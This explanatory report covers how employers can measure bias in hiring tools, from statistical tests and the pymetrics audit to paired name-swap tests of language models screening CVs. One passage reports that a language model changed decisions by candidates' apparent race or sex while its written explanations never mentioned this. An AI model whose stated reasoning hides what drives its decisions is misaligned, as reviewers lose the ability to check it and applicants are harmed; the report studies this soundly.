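Hiring usually has several stages, and a process can pass the four-fifths rule at each stage and still fail it overall. If a group's impact ratio is 0.85 at the model's screening and 0.90 at the interview, with the same group ahead both times, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77. An employer should measure the final decision as well as the model's recommendation. It should also count people who start an application and give up, since someone who can't finish a game because of a tremor has no score to compare. Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applications from the pymetrics data, so their results leave these people out.

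The impact ratio depends on the cut-off as much as on the stage. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that admits half of group A admits 42% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off until it admits only a tenth of A, it admits 6.9% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.69. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) describes how pymetrics checked its models for bias at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. The model examined most closely in the paper passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that interviewed only the top few per cent would have used a cut-off that pymetrics had not tested.

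The unit should normally be a set of people who compete with one another under the same rule, such as the applicants for one job at one employer. Combining jobs can hide a gap completely:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both jobs | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

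Combining results across jobs can hide bias in individual jobs. If one job disadvantages group A and another disadvantages group B, the two gaps can cancel out in the totals. Fair jobs can also dilute a gap. For example, if four jobs each have 100 applicants from each group, three of them might select 60 from each group while the fourth selects 60 from A but only 30 from B. The overall impact ratio (B's selection rate divided by A's) is then 0.875, although in the fourth job it is 0.5.

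Combining the results for different jobs can even create a gap between groups that exists in none of the jobs. For example, a firm's call centre might accept 80% of applicants from each of two groups, A and B, while its legal department accepts 20% from each. If 80 people from A and 20 from B apply to the legal department, and 20 from A and 80 from B apply to the call centre, the firm overall selects 32% of A and 68% of B. The firm may want to know why the groups apply for different jobs, but changing the model would not help.

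### Telling a gap from chance

An impact ratio gives no indication of how many people it covers, so a company also needs a test of statistical significance. The usual one for two selection rates is the two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group selected at the highest rate, s₂ is the selection rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the system treated both groups alike. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as significant, because two groups treated alike would differ by that much in either direction only about one time in twenty.

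In job 1, p is 130/200 = 0.65, so the denominator is √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.02) = 0.0675. The gap is 0.30, which makes z about 4.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

Small samples give much less certain results. If the system selects nine of 15 applicants from group A (60%) and six of 15 from group B (40%), the impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths line. But z is only about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. This does not show that the system is unbiased, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point gap in B's favour to a 55-point gap against it. With 50 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a z of 2.0.

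With very large numbers of applicants, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a system selects 52% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another, z is 2.8, but the impact ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the difference important. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

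An employer with few applicants can wait and combine several months of results for the same job. It can also measure the gap within each of several similar jobs and average them, rather than pooling all the applicants. Ten jobs that each have 15 applicants per group and the same 60–40 split give a combined z of about 3.5. Averaging avoids the false gap between the call centre and the legal department, but it still misses the bias in jobs 1 and 2, because their gaps cancel out. For very small groups, Fisher's exact test is safer than z, which relies on an approximation. Pymetrics' written procedure included Fisher's test.

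### Testing many jobs at once

A company that tests 100 jobs for bias at the 5% significance level should expect about five significant results even if none of the jobs has any bias. Testing one job repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If an employer runs a separate test on each month's applicants, a fair system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The company sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that job and every job ranked before it. With five jobs, the calculation might look like this:

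| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the fourth job would also be flagged. The method is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the flagged jobs, but as a result it misses some real gaps.

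A vendor that surveys hundreds of jobs needs to correct its results for multiple testing, but an employer with one job runs only one test and has nothing to correct for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcing the law, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can investigate a single employer.

The correction does not remove every source of false alarms. The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. With four or five groups, one will often be ahead by luck, especially if it is small. Pymetrics' procedure reduced this risk by leaving out any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a position.

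### What the pymetrics records showed

Bommasani and colleagues applied these tests to pymetrics' 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. They first combined all the positions, as researchers from pymetrics had done in an earlier analysis, and likewise found no racial group with an impact ratio below 0.8. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

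The picture changed when they tested each position separately, which is how the US guidelines treat hiring.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
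| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. In all, 39,986 applications from Black applicants and 115,317 from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. (The authors' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. Counted by person, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.)

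The flagged positions made up about a tenth of positions but a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were large. They received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions received at most about 170. The flagged positions tended to be large partly because a test detects a gap more easily when there are more applicants. Some of the smaller positions probably had gaps that the test could not confirm.

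The gaps at the flagged positions were large. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants there at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. That is about 29 more for every 100 applications from Black applicants to those positions, and 25 more for every 100 from Asian applicants.

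Sex made much less difference. After correction, 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. These shares are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants partly because this comparison uses eight smaller groups instead of four, which makes the most selected group likely to be further ahead of the others.

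Stanford HAI illustrates how the overall figures hid the gaps with a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was roughly the pattern they found. The published numbers better fit dilution, in which positions without a flagged gap outweigh the rest in the average. Nearly three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. If the models had often favoured Black applicants, many positions would have shown adverse impact against white applicants, but only four did.

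Sorting the positions by occupation was not enough to reveal the problem. Across 48 computing and mathematical positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet eight of those positions had adverse impact. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had very few positions. An employer that asked for evidence of fairness could therefore have received an accurate report showing that the tool had passed. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, companies usually ask whether the vendor has had the tool audited, get a report that it passed, and move on. New York City's audit rules appear to encourage the same pooling of positions and employers.

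### How far the findings reach

The largest gap in the evidence is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race or the positions they excluded.

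That is likely for the number of people affected, but less certain for the percentages. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. In 2020 the company told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its optional survey, so much of the missing data probably comes from employers that did not allow the question, rather than from applicants who refused to answer. Those employers' models might be more or less biased than the others.

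The findings would justify an investigation, but they do not show that any employer broke the law. Many of the positions may not have been covered by American law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. An American employer could also defend a gap by showing that the games predict job performance, which the researchers could not test without an independent measure of the applicants' quality. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less adverse impact, because they did not see how it chose between models.

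They also do not know whom the employers hired. A recruiter might have narrowed the gap by favouring Black applicants among those the model recommended, or widened it by doing the reverse. But a recruiter could do little for applicants the model had screened out.

Other products may behave differently. A tool that reads CVs receives names, schools and hobbies, whereas pymetrics' models had data only on how people played games. The records end in 2022, before employers began to use language models widely for screening.

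### Why the test before launch was not enough

Pymetrics took more care over bias than most vendors. Wilson and colleagues, who audited its code in 2020 with a grant from the company, describe the process. For each job, pymetrics trained many candidate models and tested them on a "bias set", a sample of people who had played its games and stated their race and sex. It kept only the models that met the four-fifths rule on this sample, and if none did, it released no model. The data scientist who built the model then completed a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist reviewed it.

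The auditors tried to defeat the test by supplying manipulated examples of successful employees, including a set with too many white men. Each time, the software either found a model that met the rule or produced no model. The auditors concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed.

Nobody has established why the correction failed to carry over to so many jobs. Dan Jurafsky, another author of the pymetrics study, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that "we don't know what is causing these disparities".

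One plausible explanation is that the bias set did not resemble the applicants. It was a random sample of past players from many jobs, whereas each model assessed applicants for one job. Black applicants to a bank's graduate programme may play the games differently from Black players in general, and white applicants may also differ from white players in general. A model can therefore have a ratio of 0.85 on the bias set and a much lower one among the bank's applicants.

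Chance is a weaker explanation. A vendor that tries many models and keeps those that pass will sometimes keep one that passed by luck. But the bias set that Wilson and colleagues examined contained 10,786 players, enough to make large chance errors unlikely. Luck could shift a ratio by a few hundredths, which hardly explains gaps averaging 29 percentage points.

Customisation may also explain some of the flagged positions. For some clients, pymetrics changed which groups it tested or replaced the four-fifths rule with another criterion, and Wilson and colleagues did not audit those models. If many of the flagged positions used customised models, the standard method may have worked better than the results suggest.

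Bana guesses that the games pick up behaviour that acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons, and she notes that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line. She also suspects that the current employees used as examples were not very diverse. The audit gives the first idea some support. Wilson and colleagues compared racial groups on individual game features and found significant differences in 18% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. These differences could explain how a model becomes biased, but not why it passed one test and failed another.

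Pymetrics should have been able to find the gaps itself. Its written procedure called for a separate analysis of each position and location, the kind Bommasani and colleagues later carried out, and the company said it re-tested deployed models every year. The audit did not cover those yearly checks. If pymetrics ran them as written, its staff would probably have seen adverse impact at some of the 82 positions.

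Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026) for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Pymetrics' agreement with the researchers allowed it to start fixing problems before publication and have the researchers document its efforts, but the paper describes none. Pymetrics deserves credit for handing over the data without the power to veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

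### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant whom one employer's model rejects may have little chance with the other employers. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to three companies in that period was judged on the same results each time. Sometimes the model was also the same, since Pymetrics used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company.

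Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly. The models rejected 10% of those who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often applicants would be rejected everywhere if decisions were independent across positions and each position's rejection rate stayed the same. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, a rough estimate of that chance is about 3% for four applications (0.418⁴) and about 0.02% for ten, much lower than the actual rates.

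The researchers also asked pymetrics to run its models on a random sample of applicants, as if each had applied everywhere. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models, and every person got recommendations from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to a more realistic range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

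However, independence is a demanding standard, because some applicants are better than others and even careful recruiters who never spoke to one another would often reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment was close to what independence predicts. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed the main reason for employers to agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the repeated rejection was due to the shared vendor.

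It is also unclear how much repeated rejection changes who ends up in work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people will be left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. Whether sharing makes a particular group more likely to be left without a job depends on the algorithms, and the paper gives hypothetical examples of both outcomes.

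They assume that algorithms rank everyone and that firms keep hiring from the same list until they have filled their jobs. Pymetrics' standard models applied a cut-off instead, so a rejected applicant did not move up when others found work. The total number of jobs may still be the same, but an applicant who keeps scoring just below the cut-off can remain unemployed for longer, and long unemployment makes employers less likely to hire them. Because the 82 flagged positions share a vendor, a single faulty method can also affect Black applicants at many companies at once.

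Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in a shared algorithm, which is that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when the outcomes depend on one system. The pymetrics study supports the claim about finding discrimination, since researchers could examine 156 employers through a single set of records. The claim about removing it is harder to judge, because there is no public evidence that anyone has tried.

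### Would people have been fairer?

An employer may accept that its system is biased but argue that the recruiters it replaced were worse. Trindel and Polli, who both worked at pymetrics, and Glazebrook make a version of this argument. They say that traditional hiring is "plagued with bias" and that carefully designed technology can reduce discrimination.

The first claim is well supported. For decades, researchers have sent employers matched applications under different names and found that recruiters respond less often to those with names associated with Black people. Outside hiring, Amsterdam measured its caseworkers for bias as part of its pilot and found that they were biased too.

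It does not follow that a given model is better. The closest to a direct comparison is a footnote in which Bommasani and colleagues cite Kline and coauthors' finding of discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. The pymetrics figure is higher, at 10.6%, but the two percentages measure different things, and neither shows whether people or models are fairer. Kline and coauthors compared fictitious applicants with equivalent qualifications, so a gap meant that employers had reacted to the name. Some of the 108 companies they studied probably used algorithms as well. The pymetrics figure compares real applicants, who may have differed in ways that matter for the job.

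The study contains no results from before the employers adopted pymetrics, so it cannot show whether the tools increased or decreased racial bias. Stanford HAI's statement that they "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence.

Other research is mixed. A 2020 working paper by MIT researchers, mentioned by HR Dive, found that employers could design hiring algorithms to improve both the diversity and the quality of the applicants they select. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which employers who followed an algorithm's advice found better or less conventional candidates, but also a study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people who decided alone. The effect evidently depends on the model, the job and the recruiters, so a company that wants to make this argument needs its own comparison.

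Comparing this year's model with last year's recruiters is risky because the applicants may have changed. It is better to have both assess the same people, without access to each other's results. Suppose 200 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. The recruiters choose 80 from A and 56 from B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The model chooses 80 from A and 66 from B, a ratio of 0.83. The model looks fairer, but it chose only ten more people from B than the recruiters did.

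When two methods judge the same applicants, the test for chance uses only those on whom they disagree:

z = difference in the number selected / √(number of disagreements)

If the recruiters and the model disagreed on 24 applicants from B, and the model chose 17 of them and the recruiters chose 7, z would be 10/√24, or about 2.04, and the improvement would be significant. If they disagreed on 64 applicants and the difference was still 10, z would be 1.25, and the employer would need more applicants before it could claim that the model was fairer.

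This comparison still doesn't show whether either method chooses the right people. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, because most companies have no later results for people the model rejected. Say an employer gives a work sample test to 40 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, and the assessors don't know what the model recommended. If six from A and 14 from B do well, the model is rejecting good applicants from both groups, but they make up more than twice as large a share of those rejected from B. (Here z is about 2.1, so even a sample this small can reveal a large difference.) The employer has to give 80 tests, many of them to people who will not get the job.

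Even when a fair comparison favours the model over the old process, another version of the model may be better. A company can test, for example, a version without the balloon game or one with a lower cut-off. This is much easier than testing a change in recruiters' habits, because a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same data. If another version selects equally capable people with a smaller gap, the current version's advantage over the former recruiters is a poor reason to keep it.

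### When to measure again

A result applies only to the applicants, model and cut-off that produced it. A new recruiting campaign can change who applies, and a vendor can retrain a model without the employer noticing. The job may change as well. Bana recommends regular checks because "your algorithm is probably not changing at the rate that your work is".

An employer should check again after any known change, and otherwise at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter for a job with many applicants and once a year for a smaller one. It should set the dates in advance, because someone who keeps checking until a gap appears or disappears will eventually get that result by chance. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through the year, the employer should also analyse the two periods separately, because a combined figure could hide a new gap, just as combining jobs can.

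## Testing language models in the job they are given

Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job and could test every one before releasing it. Many companies now build on a general language model instead. This is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and replies to any written instructions, called a prompt. An employer might write the prompt "decide whether this applicant should get an interview", add a CV and act on the answer.

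The employer can't reweight the training data or choose a better label, because the developer has already trained the model on text the employer has never seen. In an index cited by Stanford HAI that scores leading models on openness, only K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think earned any points for disclosing the data from the main stage of training.

A language model's output is also harder to count. A pymetrics model produced a score, and everyone above the cut-off passed. A language model may summarise a CV, suggest a salary or answer a complaint, and one model may do all three for the same company. It can be biased in one task and not in another. The developer cannot test every use in advance, and often only the deployer knows the full prompt. Before launch, the deployer's main evidence about bias therefore comes from its own test of the model on the task it will do.

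### The paired test

A company can test a language model as researchers have tested recruiters, with matched applications under different names, and at little cost:

1. Collect real inputs, such as several hundred recent CVs, and remove the names.
2. Make two versions of each that differ only in a signal of group membership. A name can signal race or sex, a graduation year can signal age, and an award from a disability organisation can signal disability.
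3. Run the versions separately, with the same prompt, job advert and settings that the finished system will use.
4. Run one version a second time without changes, since some models give different answers to identical inputs.
5. Compare the two decisions on each CV, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

The company assigns the groups itself, so it doesn't need to know the race or disability of any real applicant.

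A name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race, so a test with only a few names per group may pick up something other than race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used at least 670 different full names for each of six racial and ethnic groups and checked whether models could recognise the groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. Finding no gap for Native American applicants would therefore be weak evidence that a model treats them equally.

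Suppose a company runs 1,000 pairs of CVs, with a typically white name in version A and a typically Black name in version B:

| | B accepted | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 330 | 70 | 400 |
| A rejected | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

The model accepts 40% of the A versions and 37% of the B versions. The impact ratio is 0.37 / 0.40 = 0.925, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but McNemar's test shows that the difference is real. This test is the squared form of the one for comparing a model with recruiters. It too uses only the disagreements, which here are the 110 CVs where the model accepts one version and rejects the other. If the names made no difference on average, the model would accept only the A version for about 55 of these CVs and only the B version for about 55.

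chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2

Here b is the number of CVs accepted only in version A, and c is the number accepted only in version B. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a result of 8.2 or higher less than once in 200 tests. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, to correct for small samples, which gives 7.6. The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the company had compared 1,000 white applicants with 1,000 different Black applicants and found the same acceptance rates, z would have been only 1.4, and chance could easily have explained the gap.

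The qualifications in each pair are identical, so only the name can explain the gap. Out of every 10,000 applicants, about 300 fewer would get an interview with names like those in version B than with names like those in version A.

The repeat run in step 4 shows how much of the disagreement is random. If the model changes its decision on 100 of the 1,000 CVs when they are rerun unchanged, most of the 110 disagreements are probably noise, although noise would not explain the 70–40 split. If it changes only five decisions, the names account for most of the disagreements.

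A paired test can miss bias that does not depend on the signal it changes, such as a name. Suppose a model marks down career breaks, and more women than men have taken one. The test compares the same CV, with the same break, under a man's name and a woman's name, so it finds no gap even though the model rejects more women in use. The company therefore also needs to measure selection rates by group once the system is in use. Selection rates can also miss bias that a paired test would find, if a preference for one group's names offsets a disadvantage to that group elsewhere.

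### When the test becomes more realistic

A model that passes a simple paired test can still fail one that more closely resembles the job. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real information technology CVs with varied signals of race and sex. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompts gave little other context, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models tested.

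The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from two points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of six to nine points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and the models usually favoured women too, by smaller margins. Deleting the phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity, which seemed a likely cause, left the gaps about as large.

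Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. A recruiter who checked only the model's explanations could therefore miss the discrimination.

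Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may indicate more than a candidate's race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race.

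They did this by changing the models' calculations as they ran. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers found the direction, u, in which these vectors differ on average between text about Black people and text about white people, and shifted each vector v to a neutral midpoint, b, along that direction:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

They made the same change for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Only a company that runs an open model itself can make this change, since commercial developers don't give customers access to these vectors. A similar change backfired in *Fair on the Surface?*, so a company that tries it should run the paired test again afterwards.

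Even these prompts were simpler than most real ones and had no detailed job descriptions. The tests show that results from a plain prompt can mislead, but not by how much they would mislead a particular employer.

### Associations and decisions

Psychologists use word-association tests to look for stereotypes that people would not express openly. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the method to test eight language models for 21 stereotypes in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They use "bias" to mean a stereotyped association, which need not lead to unequal treatment.

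A typical prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the share of Ben's words that fit it, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. GPT-4 had done well on existing tests of bias, but when asked to label words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

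The study also tested the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Across all eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes affected such decisions.

This is good evidence that a model can avoid openly prejudiced answers and still use stereotypes. It is weaker evidence about any particular hiring tool, which would rarely have to give two people opposite jobs. The word test resembles a business decision even less. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) point out that words like "dark" and "light" have good and bad meanings unrelated to skin.

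Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models for 15 stereotypes. They ran it with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. For OpenAI, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

| Developer | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
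| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the stereotyping sharply in two cases and hardly at all in the others. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money may end up using a system it has not tested.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias in Language Models* that simple tests did not even identify which model was least biased in realistic tasks. They studied links between sex and occupation in seven models, all now old. One simple test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and checked whether a model understood "he" better than "she" in the same place. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. Lum and colleagues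 chose these tasks as plausible uses and did not take the prompts from records of real requests.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the simple tests. When the same measures were applied to three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in about three. The results of the realistic tasks did not agree with one another either. If that holds more widely, a good result for a model that writes product descriptions is weak evidence of how biased the same model would be when screening CVs.

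### Newer models and the direction of the bias

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that only one of 14 language models, the oldest, favoured white men, although much of the public discussion assumes that such models do, as many human recruiters have. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. They compared men's and women's names in the same way for 13 of the models.

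| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names and four had no significant racial gap. The largest racial gap among them was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest gap between the sexes was 5.80 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably first reversed the bias and have since moved it towards zero. Their explanation is plausible, but the early part of it depends on a single model from 2023.

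The results are encouraging for several models, but they apply only to the conditions of the test. The prompt gave the company's name, the job title and the location but no description of the work, and the researchers switched reasoning off where they could. Adding context changed Karvonen and Marks's results considerably, so GPT-5.4-mini might not stay neutral with a real employer's prompt.

The study also shows how many pairs a company may need. Gemma-4-31B decided differently on 547 of the 24,024 pairs. At that rate, an employer testing 1,000 pairs could expect about 23 disagreements, split roughly 15 to 8, which chance could easily explain. The employer would need about 4,000 pairs to have a good chance of detecting the gap. A smaller test can rule out a large bias but not a gap of less than one percentage point.

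That study could not detect age bias because age never varied within a pair. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for it in ten open models, all released in 2025 or later, using jobs in 76 occupations. Each model had to choose between two candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year. They tested each model after it had learned from raw text and again after post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

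All ten finished models were less likely to choose the candidate when the graduation year implied an age over 45 instead of under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training had widened this gap in eight of the ten, and by 3.6 points on average. In IBM's Granite 4, the gap grew from nothing to ten points. The changes in the race and sex gaps were small on average and came mostly from a few models.

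The same training also made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and past jobs matched the vacancy. As a result, the models agreed more often, including about whom to reject. Among older candidates, 20.1% were rejected more often than not by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of younger candidates. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model may therefore fare no better with a different model at another employer.

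Age is harder than race to test with paired résumés. If only the graduation year is changed, the older candidate has the same listed experience as the younger one, and a recruiter might wonder what the older candidate did in the extra years. Some of the gap in how the two are treated may be a reaction to those unexplained years rather than to age. Even so, an employer that tests only for race and sex bias would miss the gap.

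### One CV, several outputs

A company that uses a model for several steps needs to test each one. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs, for two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. The difference averaged $899 for GPT-4o-mini. The models suggested management jobs only slightly more often for men, while their recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive.

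In the tests by Gao and colleagues, most models invited women to interview more often than men. The two studies used different models and CVs, so they don't contradict each other. An employer's system could still plausibly invite more women than men to interview and offer the women less money.

Part of the salary gap comes from the test's design, because the male and female versions differed in wording as well as names. They described men as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where these had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. Real applicants may describe themselves in these ways, so the wording matters in practice, but a company that wants to know the effect of the name has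 to keep everything else the same.

McNemar's test works only for yes-or-no decisions. When the output is an amount, the company can calculate the difference within each pair and test whether the average is zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

Suppose a customer service model suggests goodwill payments for 400 complaints, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's name. It suggests £1.20 more on average for the men, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of £10. The t-statistic is 1.20 / (10 / √400) = 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

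Free text is the hardest output to compare. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly a million CV summaries from four older models. Each summary had three sentences of facts and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers ran every input twice to measure random variation. Changing the applicant's name altered the wording slightly more than a repeat run did, mostly in the later sentences and in the open models. The facts stayed largely the same, and the average tone hardly differed between groups.

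But the averages hid some large individual differences. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could help or harm the same applicant, with no consistent advantage for any group. Comparing selection rates would miss this because it isn't bias between groups, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a name still has reason to complain. To find such cases, a company has to measure how often the decision changes when only the name changes, as well as the overall gap between groups.

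### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to different models to compare their scores. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), published in 2021, is widely used to test for social bias. Many of its questions mention two people from different groups and ask something the text does not answer, such as which of them is bad at maths. The correct reply is that there isn't enough information. A model that often names the person who fits the stereotype gets a poor score.

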